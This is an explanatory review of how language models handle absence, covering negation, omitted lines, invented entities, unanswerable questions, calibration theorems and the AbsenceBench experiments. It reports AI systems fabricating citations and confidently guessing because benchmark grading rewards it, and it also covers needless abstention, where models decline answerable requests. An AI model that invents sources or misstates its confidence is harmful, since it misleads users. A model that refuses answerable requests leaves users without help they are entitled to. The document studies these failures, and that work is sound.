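# How Language Models Represent and Reason About Absence and Negative Facts

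## Four kinds of absence and the terms used to study them

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and their users often ask about things that are missing, do not exist or cannot be known. The models often answer as if the thing were there. The most visible result is fabrication, which is specific content presented as fact that corresponds to nothing real. Many papers call it hallucination.

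Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, examine a reference on single-session mental-health treatments that an AI system generated for a study in 2025. It credits J. L. Schleider, M. R. Abel and J. R. Weisz with "Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions", published in 2022 in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. No such article exists, although Schleider does study single-session treatments for teenagers and the other two have published with Schleider. The journal is real, and the page range is plausible for the volume. The DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like the journal's real DOIs but leads nowhere.

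The output doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have had no internal signal that the article was missing. It may have had no information about the article and wrongly concluded that it existed, since the model also lacks information about many obscure articles that do exist. Or an internal signal may have marked the reference as doubtful, and the model produced it anyway. Researchers want to know which of these happens, and whether the same fault explains failures on quite different tasks, such as overlooking a line deleted from a document.

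### Four tasks

Work on absence covers at least four abilities, and success at one need not carry over to the others. Here is an example of each:

- Understanding "not" in a sentence: "Which birds on this list cannot fly?"
- Noticing that someone has left text out: "The original runs 117, 121, 125, 129 and my copy runs 117, 125, 129. What did I miss?"
- Recognising that a named thing does not exist: "When did the conference Methods in Intelligent Human first take place?"
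- Recognising that a question cannot be answered: "The vet prescribed my dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. How much should I give her?"

In the question about birds, the word "cannot" marks the absence, and the model has to recognize that it reverses the meaning. A correct reply states a negative fact, a true statement that something is not the case, such as "penguins cannot fly". When an item is omitted, as 121 was from the copied sequence, no word marks the gap, so finding it requires comparing the copy with the original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests models on this task. It removes lines from poems, numbers from sequences and changed lines from software updates, then gives models both versions and asks for the missing pieces.

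When a name is invented, the words are present but the thing they name does not exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made up "Methods in Intelligent Human" by joining a common opening of conference names to a rarer phrase from the same category. They kept only names with no exact match in a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). This check is itself an inference from absence, because a name missing from even a very large collection may still be in use somewhere. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) needed questions about nonexistent papers and court cases, and discarded any candidate whose title came close to a match in four databases. Librarians face the same difficulty without the databases. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia, whose staff receive requests for documents that chatbots have made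 up, says "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" (quoted in Vergano, *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*).

The dog in the last example is real and has a weight, which the question leaves out. An unanswerable question is one with no correct definite answer, or none that the information given can support. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, who supply the example, sort such questions into six groups:

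- questions to which nobody has an agreed answer;
- questions that rest on a false statement;
- questions about events after the model's training;
- questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint;
- questions whose accompanying text lacks a key detail;
- questions that leave the user's intention unclear.

The groups overlap, as Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge, and so do the four tasks. The correct answer to "Does Methods in Intelligent Human exist?" is no, but "When did it first take place?" has no correct answer because it carries a false presupposition, the untrue assumption that the conference exists. Across six models, Jung and Gonen found that replies went along with an invented name in 16.2% of cases when the question was whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when the question was what the name meant. A model may therefore be able to judge that a thing is not real and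 still describe it to a user who assumes that it is.

One fabricated reference can pass through both situations. It begins as the reply to a request that no real article satisfies, and once it is in print, other people encounter it as the name of an article that does not exist. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes finding a reference to "Education governance and datafication", a paper under his name that he never wrote. A search turned up a second version with a co-author and a different journal. A student who asks a chatbot to summarise either version is asking a question with a false presupposition.

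Questions that have an answer the model doesn't know should be separated from all of these. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. The dissertation exists and the chatbots only lacked knowledge of its title, but the titles they invented look just like those models invent for works that do not exist. Naboulsi built this distinction into the study by dividing its 900 questions equally among famous works, obscure but real works, and works that do not exist.

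### How a language model produces an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Researchers call this next-token prediction. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

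In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that follow in an enormous body of text. This favors true continuations only to the extent that they are more likely than false ones. In a reference, a journal's name makes a volume number likely, and a volume number makes a page range likely, whether or not the article exists. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the typical fabricated citation, which combines real-sounding surnames from the right field, a reputable venue and a title close to those of real papers, but matches no publication.

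A model that has learned a fact well puts most of the probability on one continuation. Otherwise, it spreads the probability over many that look equally good, and its answer may change from one attempt to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. *GhostCite* (2026) reports a similar pattern in citations, with valid references recurring much more consistently across repeated runs than invented ones. Generating one token at a time may not be the cause of these errors, since Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time, and their analysis covers any model fitted to the statistics of language.

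Nearly all current models calculate those probabilities using an operation called attention, a weighted look-up over the tokens present in the text. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores each token available to it by comparing that token's key with the query of the token it is working on. It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. If sᵢ is the score of token i, its weight is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(sⱼ) over all the tokens.

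If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the matching token, which scored 2, gets a weight of about 0.79 and the others get about 0.11 each. If the matching token is deleted, the remaining two get 0.5 each, and the look-up returns an average of two irrelevant values. It cannot return nothing, and the deleted token leaves no key for a query to match. Fu and colleagues hypothesize that this is why models tend to overlook omissions. But a model has many layers of attention, and later ones could in principle detect that an earlier look-up found only poor matches.

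Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular disposition to answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on examples so that it follows instructions. They then optimise it for responses that people prefer and, more recently, also for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem.

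These stages change what a model does when it has nothing to offer. Naboulsi compared base models with later versions of the same models and varied the wording of the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of responses with a fabricated or misused citation rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained versions and fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the base models. Naboulsi acknowledges two limits to these results. The low figure for the base models partly reflects a failure to do what the prompt asked, since one of them produced a citation in only 5.3% of its responses, against 76.3% for its final release. The rise in the post-trained versions doesn't prove that training rewards fabrication, because a model that had only learned to follow instructions would also supply citations on request.

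Reasoning models are models trained to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. If a model writes "the dog's weight is missing" as one of these steps, the text then contains tokens for the missing fact, and the model can attend to them. But Kirichenko and colleagues saw reasoning models make up the missing detail, or give a firm final answer after steps that had expressed doubt.

### Answering and abstaining

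Abstention means declining to give a definite answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or "the text does not say". Whether a model should abstain depends on what it has to go on, which gives four outcomes:

| | The model gives a definite answer | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| It has enough to answer | Right answer | Needless abstention |
| It does not have enough to answer | Unsupported answer | Right abstention |

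The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) counts five outcomes, because a model can also answer an answerable question wrongly. It measures how often a model abstains when it should with abstention recall, which is the number of correct abstentions divided by the sum of correct abstentions, answers to unanswerable questions, and wrong answers to answerable questions. This formula treats a wrong answer as a case where the model should have abstained. Read that way, a wrong answer is another unsupported answer, and four outcomes are enough. The survey measures needless abstention separately, as the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

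A study needs both measures. In the following invented example, each of three models gets 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. For simplicity, every answer to an answerable question is correct.

| Model | Right answers | Needless abstentions | Right abstentions | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always answers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Chooses | 85 | 15 | 80 | 20 |

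On the unanswerable questions alone, the model that always abstains scores 100%, ahead of 80% for the model that chooses when to abstain, even though a model that never gives an answer is useless. When all 200 questions are pooled, the model that chooses gets 82.5% right and the other two get 50% each. But the pooled score depends on the mixture of questions, and a test made up almost entirely of answerable ones favours a model that never abstains. If 95% of the questions were answerable, the model that always answers would score 95%, ahead of 84.75% for the model that chooses.

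Something similar happens with real models. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2% of all its responses, but it declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of them. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabrications. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined and fabricated in 13.0% of its responses. Opus 4.8 therefore fabricated less often per request than Sonnet 4.5, but more often per reference supplied. This comparison is rough because the models did not all see the same passages equally often. The figures also don't show how many of Opus 4.8's abstentions were needless, because an expert would have to judge whether a suitable paper exists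 for each passage.

A hedged answer falls between a flat answer and a refusal, and studies classify it differently. Kirichenko and colleagues count a response that communicates uncertainty or caveats as an abstention, while Wen and colleagues allow for partial abstention, such as when a model says it cannot answer and then guesses. In practice, models hedge too rarely for hedging to work as a warning. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in about three-quarters of wrong answers. Of 471 attempted answers to questions that left out what they referred to, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

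### Where the evidence comes from

Theory defines what counts as a correct response. Logic offers two rules for facts that a source does not record, treating them as false (the closed-world assumption) or as unknown (the open-world assumption), and statistics shows when a model that has learned from text is bound to make errors. In controlled experiments, researchers delete a line or swap a real name for an invented one, so they know the right response in advance, but few people would ask the resulting questions. Researchers also take measurements inside models to find signals that do not appear in the output. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), for instance, reports that reasoning models' internal states indicate whether a problem is solvable, yet the models still fail to abstain from unsolvable ones. Audits of real documents, such as *LLM hallucinations in the wild*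 (2026), check for citations to works that do not exist. Nobody knows beforehand how many of these citations the documents contain or which program, if any, produced them.

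## What logic and statistics say about absence and invented answers

### When a missing entry means "no"

A source that does not mention something may settle the matter or leave it open, depending on what the source is supposed to contain. Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026), in *ClosureBench*, use the example of a company's deployment record. It shows that a program called Service F has passed its unit tests (checks on its separate parts), but it has no entry on whether anyone has approved its release. Whether Service F counts as approved depends on the rule for reading the gap:

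- Under the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter set out for databases in 1978, a fact is false if the record neither states nor implies it. Service F has no approval.
- Under the open-world assumption, such a fact is unknown. Somebody may have approved Service F without entering it.
- Under local closure, whoever keeps the record declares some kinds of fact complete. If approvals are among them, Service F has no approval. If only test results are, its approval is unknown.

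The company also has a rule that a service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. Service F's missing approval doesn't establish that it may not go live, because the rule describes one way to get permission and there may be others. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore first apply the rules to the recorded facts. If the statement in question follows, it is true. If it doesn't follow and the record explicitly denies it, it is false. The closure rule applies only when neither happens. Under local closure, "Service F may go live" is then false only if the record is complete for permissions to go live, and a complete list of approvals is not enough to meet that condition.

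Scope matters too, because a source can be complete and still not cover the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking whether any paper in any track of a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the official index of all titles lacks the phrase, the answer is no. If the top 20 results of a keyword search lack it, the answer is unknown, since those results are only a sample. If the person has only the main track's official index and it lacks the phrase, the answer is also unknown, because that index is complete but doesn't cover the other tracks.

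A justified "no" therefore needs complete coverage of what the question asks about. Answering "no" without that coverage is over-closure, and answering "unknown" despite having it is under-closure. Both groups of researchers build tests for language models from these distinctions.

### How much a failed search proves

Few sources come with a statement that they are complete. Someone searching a citation database for a paper usually knows only that the database contains many papers and lacks some. In that case, a probability is more useful than an answer of "false" or "unknown".

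If 100 of 200 references belong to real papers and the other 100 are invented, a reference picked at random has a 50% chance of being real. A search that finds 95% of the real papers and never returns a false hit will miss 5 real papers and all 100 inventions, so a reference it misses has a 5 in 105 chance of being real, or about 5%. If the search finds only 30% of the real papers, it misses 70 of them along with the 100 inventions, and a missing reference still has a 70 in 170 chance of being real, or about 41%.

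In general, let p be the chance that the paper exists before the search, and h the share of existing papers that the search finds. After a miss,

P(exists | miss) = p(1 − h) / (p(1 − h) + 1 − p)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the chance that the paper exists divided by the chance that it does not. A miss multiplies the odds by 1 − h. If the search returns false hits for a share f of nonexistent papers, the multiplier is (1 − h)/(1 − f).

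If there are no false hits, an empty result from a search that finds everything (h = 1) reduces the chance to zero, as the closed-world assumption would, while an empty result from a search that could never find the thing (h = 0) leaves the chance unchanged. Only in the second case is it strictly true that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have analysed arguments from absence in similar probabilistic terms.

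The starting chance matters as much as the quality of the search:

| Chance of existing before the search | After a miss, if the search finds 95% | After a miss, if the search finds 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 50% | 5% | 41% |
| 99% | 83% | 99% |

The bottom row might describe references in a carefully edited book. Most of the references that even a thorough search misses there belong to real papers, so an auditor who called every miss a fabrication would usually be wrong. More searches help only if they fail independently, so searching eight copies of the same database achieves no more than searching it once. Eight independent misses by the 30% search lower a 50% chance that a paper exists to about 5%, roughly what one miss by the better search achieves.

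The same arithmetic applies to a language model that can draw only on what it learned in training. If it has learned nothing about a supposedly famous book, that is strong evidence that the book doesn't exist, because the training data would almost certainly have covered it. The same gap is only weak evidence against the existence of an obscure conference paper. A model that treated the two cases alike would make mistakes even if it detected every gap in its knowledge.

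### Why a good predictor invents things

Suppose a model treated its training text as a complete record and gave zero probability to any statement outside it. If the text were free of errors, the model would never state a falsehood, but it would predict badly, because new text keeps introducing new facts. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) shows that a model that predicts well has to give some probability to statements outside its training text, and that this leads it to produce false ones.

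Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Sentences like it are common, so a good predictor gives them a fair amount of probability. But no rule determines who ate what, and if a model makes up such a sentence, it will almost certainly be false. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. They contrast them with systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, that a model can work out after learning the rule.

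In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, originally Alan Turing's, for estimating how much probability should go to facts that the training text lacks. It divides the number of facts that appear exactly once by the total number of mentions, counting repeats. Suppose there are ten birthday notices: four for Ana, three for Ben, and one each for Cem, Dina and Eli. If someone removes one notice at random, there is a 3 in 10 chance that the other nine do not mention that person. The method therefore estimates that about 30% of future notices will concern someone new. This estimate is rough with only ten notices, but it becomes accurate as their number grows.

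Kalai and Vempala then assume that the model is calibrated, meaning its probabilities match real frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. Likewise, statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability appear in real text with that probability on average. If about 30% of future statements will be absent from the training data, about 30% of the model's output must be too. The model cannot distinguish the true statements in this portion from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of this output is false.

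For n training documents, the result holds with at least 99% probability over the training data:

share of false output ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√n

Suppose n is one million, 30% of the facts appear once, miscalibration is 2%, and there is one true statement for every million false ones. The bound is then 0.30 − 0.02 − 0.0003 − 0.007, so at least 27% of the model's output on this kind of fact is false.

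The proof assumes that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, contain no errors and state at most one fact each. It also assumes that the model writes without a prompt and that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency. Most of these simplifications make the model's task easier, and Kalai and Vempala expect more errors in realistic conditions. The assumption about unseen statements makes the task harder, because it removes any pattern from which a model could infer a new truth. They allow a looser version of this assumption, but say that the bound weakens when people's habits are predictable. For example, a model trained on text showing that someone eats the same lunch every day can be right about a lunch that wasn't in the text.

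### From writing an answer to judging one

Birthdays and lunches are a narrow class of facts, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a more general argument. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later published a revised version as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They compare writing a valid statement with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and prove that a model must do badly at writing valid statements if it must do badly at judging them.

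The proof turns the model into a judge. Half the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. With V as the number of valid statements,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

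The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model generates statements the judge would accept and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

For example, if a person's birthday is absent from the training text, the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Leaving aside "I don't know" for now, one date is valid and 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The valid date makes up half the test, so the judge's error rate is 1/2. No date passes the threshold, so δ is zero. The formula then gives a writing error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which rounds to the same figure.

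Kalai and colleagues use this reduction to recover the earlier result about facts seen once and extend it to models that receive prompts and may abstain. For example, they say that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This figure is an approximation for very large training sets. With perfect calibration, the exact formula gives a minimum of about 19% for a billion training examples, but only about 8% for a million. They also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is no higher than the share of facts seen once, apart from a term that shrinks as the data grow. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship.

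Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as "I don't know" appears in the text, and otherwise it still has to produce a date.

Invented references do not fit this explanation well. Published papers usually appear many times, on their authors' web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent titles. Kalai and colleagues agree that few references should appear only once, and suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

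Kalai and colleagues' reduction also covers such faults. Their example is an old-fashioned trigram model, which predicts each word from only the two before it. The model must treat "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" alike, because the pronoun comes too early to affect its prediction. If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A poor model can therefore cause errors even when the data has no gaps. Kalai and colleagues offer this only as a possible reason that current models invent references, and the example doesn't prove it.

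### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where pretraining taught it to guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has probability c of being right, answering earns c points on average and abstaining earns none, so answering is better even when c is 1%. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chat responses on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an abstention may score lower than a fair answer that contains fabrications.

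A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns c − (1 − c)L on average. This is above zero when c is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L:

L = t/(1 − t)

At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, at t = 0.75 it is 3, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 version of the paper mistakenly gives 2 for t = 0.75, which the 2026 version corrects.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers. At 70% confidence, the expected score is −0.2, so the model should abstain. Giving t points for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive.

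Kalai and colleagues report how two OpenAI models did on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last three columns of this table apply different penalties to their results, in points per 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
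| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini despite giving more than three times as many of them. Even a penalty of 1 puts GPT-5-mini well ahead. Both then score below a model that never answers, but neither had been told about a penalty when it took the test. Kalai and colleagues therefore want each question's instructions to state the penalty, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers, and they tried this on several models. They concede that the ordinary format is closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering.

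The argument shows that common tests reward guessing. Developers use test scores to choose data, designs and training methods, so this reward plausibly shapes their models, but neither version of the paper measures how much fabrication it causes. The proof also assumes that every question has an answer that would earn the point. If a question has no correct answer and the grader gives the point for abstaining, guessing earns nothing. The incentive to guess therefore comes from tests that contain few such questions or give no credit for recognising them.

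### Models that can abstain or search

Kalai and colleagues disagree with some researchers and journalists who have concluded from results like these that fabrication is inevitable. They argue that this is true only of base models, since a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer what those cover, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never fabricate.

Such a program avoids the bound because it is miscalibrated. In the birthday example, count "I don't know" as a valid response, and suppose that the training text always gives a date. A model that always answers "I don't know" then gives a response that never appears in the training text, so δ is 1. Subtracting 1 takes the bound below zero, so it no longer requires any errors. Pretraining encourages calibration, but post-training can undo it. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice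 questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. The bounds therefore describe the pretrained model and set no minimum error rate for the chatbot that people use.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question the focus on calibration. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If the training data are all true, a model that produces falsehoods must be innovating. Conversely, they prove that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about sparse truths and unseen statements, a model that innovates will, with high probability, produce falsehoods whether or not it is calibrated. Miscalibration alone therefore doesn't prevent falsehoods. To avoid them, the model has to stop producing new statements of this kind, as a model that always abstains does.

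Kalai and Vempala's second bound, which drops the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected frequency, weakens as the training set grows. If one unseen statement in a million could be true, that bound no longer guarantees any falsehoods at about a million documents. Das and Srivastava's bounds do not depend on the size of the training set, so more data alone cannot eliminate falsehoods from a model that still innovates. But their framework counts as true only what the source of the training text could contain, and treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true, so it does not account for a model that correctly works out something new.

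A system that abstains to avoid fabricating leaves some questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses computability theory to examine this trade-off, studying how many questions a system can be guaranteed to answer without fabricating. Related work examines what a learner can do if it sees only valid examples and nobody points out errors. Das and Srivastava describe a result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan that such a learner can eventually produce new examples that are all valid. According to Kalai and colleagues, later work found that for many kinds of language, the learner can do this only by failing to cover the full range of valid examples.

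Search can give a model facts that its training left out or it failed to retain. Kalai and Vempala note that looking facts up in a database can help even if the database was built only from the training data. But a search can fail, and right-or-wrong grading then still rewards guessing. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues add that some questions can't be answered, no matter how large the model is or how well it searches.

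The theorem about facts seen once assumes that each question has one correct answer, which the model may not have learned, so it does not cover questions about things that do not exist. Kalai and Vempala mention the prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true completion. The general reduction can include such prompts if "there are no such elves" counts as a valid response, but the number of facts seen once cannot then be used to estimate the error rate.

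These results also don't explain mistakes about a document in the model's prompt. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for such mistakes, since one can check an answer against the document and discard it if it doesn't match. For example, a model given both a poem and a copy with one line deleted may still overlook the deletion, even though it has all the information it needs to find it.

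## Experiments that remove text from documents

A short program can find a line deleted from a poem by checking whether each line of the original appears in the copy. Fu and colleagues used AbsenceBench to measure how well language models do this. Other researchers have since tested a harder version, in which a model reviews a document without a complete copy to compare it with.

### The test and its scores

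AbsenceBench has 4,302 items of three kinds: poems of 100 to 1,000 lines; number sequences in ascending, descending or random order; and proposed edits to popular software projects, each with 10 to 200 added or deleted lines. Fu and colleagues removed about 10% of the lines or numbers from each item, and in code they removed only changed lines that occurred once in the edit. The prompt showed the original before the shortened version, and for poems it described a student practising a recitation. The two versions together average about 5,000 tokens, far fewer than current models can take in.

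The score is F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of the missing lines that the model lists, and precision is the share of the listed lines that really are missing:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 10 lines are removed from a 100-line poem, and a model lists 12 lines as missing, 9 of them correctly. Its precision is 75%, its recall 90% and its F1 about 82%. Recall alone would be a poor measure, because a model that copied out the whole poem would score 100%. That model's precision would be only 10%, so its F1 would be about 18%.

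Fu and colleagues tested 14 models in 2025, two of them both with and without reasoning steps ("thinking"). These are some of the F1 scores, in percent:

| Model | Average | Code changes | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.2 | 30.9 | 95.4 | 87.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.6 | 40.0 | 96.0 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 91.4 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 57.5 | 54.3 |
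| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 21.9 | 4.9 |

The highest average of any model was 71.2, and none scored above 40.0 on code changes. Mixtral, which scored lowest, gets a perfect score on the "needle in a haystack" test, where a model has to find an out-of-place sentence in a long text, at a similar length.

Scores for newer models are scarce. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026. The closest thing to an update is *The Text Uncanny Valley* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with AbsenceBench's. It tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku on the task, using commercial contracts, code changes and school mathematics problems, and describes their performance as still far from the maximum. All three models date from 2025, so the result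 is weak evidence about the strongest models released since.

### Inserted lines, sparse omissions and thinking

To check whether the low scores only meant that models are bad at comparing long texts, Fu and colleagues inserted lines at the same rate instead of removing them, and asked three of the models to list the extra ones. All three scored about 99.5 on poems and between 86.2 and 97.1 on code changes. On average, they scored 56.9 points higher than with removals.

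This control is flawed because the inserted lines came from a Harry Potter dataset, and the prompt told the model that the extra lines had to do with Harry Potter. A model could spot them in a nineteenth-century poem without looking at the original. Tong and colleagues made the comparison fairer by writing contract clauses, code edits and arithmetic problems to match the surrounding text, and their prompt gave no hint about the topic. The three models they tested still came close to a perfect score on lines inserted into code. Invented lines may stand out in subtler ways, but the difference between insertions and omissions doesn't seem to depend on the Harry Potter material.

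Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues varied the share of removed lines between zero and a half, and scores on poems and numbers tended to rise as more lines were removed. They suggest that heavy deletion leaves longer unbroken gaps, so a model that has started to copy out missing lines can keep going. The scoring may account for part of the effect, because wrongly listing lines that are still present lowers the score less when more lines are missing. For example, copying out the entire original earns an F1 of 18% when a tenth of the lines are missing but 67% when half are.

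Length explained a little over half of the variation in scores across the three models for poems, but only 8% for code changes. This makes the code result harder to understand, because the code changes are on average much shorter than the poems.

Thinking helped a little, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 63.6 to 71.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 66.9 to 69.6. Fu and colleagues did not calculate error bars, so small differences such as Claude's could be noise. Thinking used about 8,000 extra tokens per item, more than both versions of the text combined, and Fu and colleagues suspect that models use those tokens to reconstruct the document. In the later tests on contracts, thinking consistently helped GPT-5.2 but mostly did not help Gemini 3.0 Flash.

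### The attention-gap hypothesis

To test their idea that a deleted line leaves attention nothing to match, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had removed text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. The gains they report, 24.5%, 46.8% and 54.5%, are relative to the starting scores. A row of ten underscores also helped, but less.

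The next table sets the marker results beside those for inserted lines:

| Model and text | Removed lines | Removed lines, gaps marked | Inserted lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, poems | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, code | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, poems | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, code | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, poems | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 |
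| Llama 4 Maverick, code | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

The hypothesis predicts this improvement, but so does almost any other explanation. A marker gives attention something to match, but it also shows where the gap is, so the model no longer has to search. It can find the line before the marker in the original and copy whatever follows, up to the line after the marker. Markers would also help a tired human proofreader, but that would not show that the proofreader is unable to see gaps. An experiment could separate the two effects by scattering markers through the copy, including at places where nothing is missing. Attention would still have something to match, but the markers would no longer reveal which places have missing text.

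Even with a marker at every gap, GPT-4.1-mini finds barely half of the omissions in poems, so the lack of an anchor cannot be the only problem. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why scores differ so much between kinds of text. A deleted number leaves no more trace than a deleted line of code, and the two kinds of document are of similar length, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking scores 96.0 on number sequences and 40.0 on code. In many sequences the neighbouring numbers reveal the gap, as when 117 is followed by 125 in a list that goes up by fours. Models seem able to make this inference from the numbers that remain.

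Some of the trouble with code may come from how models split it into tokens. When Tong and colleagues put a space after the first character of words in both versions of a code change, all three models they tested found missing lines more reliably, and they improved further as more words were split. Tong and colleagues think the spaces break long names such as "getUserByEmailAndPassword" into pieces that are easier to handle. On contracts and mathematics problems, inserting spaces at random places inside words made models worse, though they partly recovered when every letter was separated. Finding omissions seems to depend on matching the exact wording of two texts, which can fail for reasons unrelated to absence.

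Reading order is another possible explanation. A line missing from the copy is an extra line in the original, so finding omissions and finding insertions are logically the same task with the texts swapped. In both studies, however, the original came first. In chatbots of this kind, each token can draw only on earlier ones. The model can therefore compare an inserted line with the original as it processes that line, but it processes a removed line before it reaches the copy. Putting the shortened version first would show how much this matters, but neither group reports trying it.

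Fu and colleagues' initial hypothesis is that models miss omissions at least partly because missing text leaves nothing to attend to. They did not measure attention inside a model. The evidence so far fits this hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the attention mechanism prevents models from detecting omissions in principle.

### Judges that miss what a medical note leaves out

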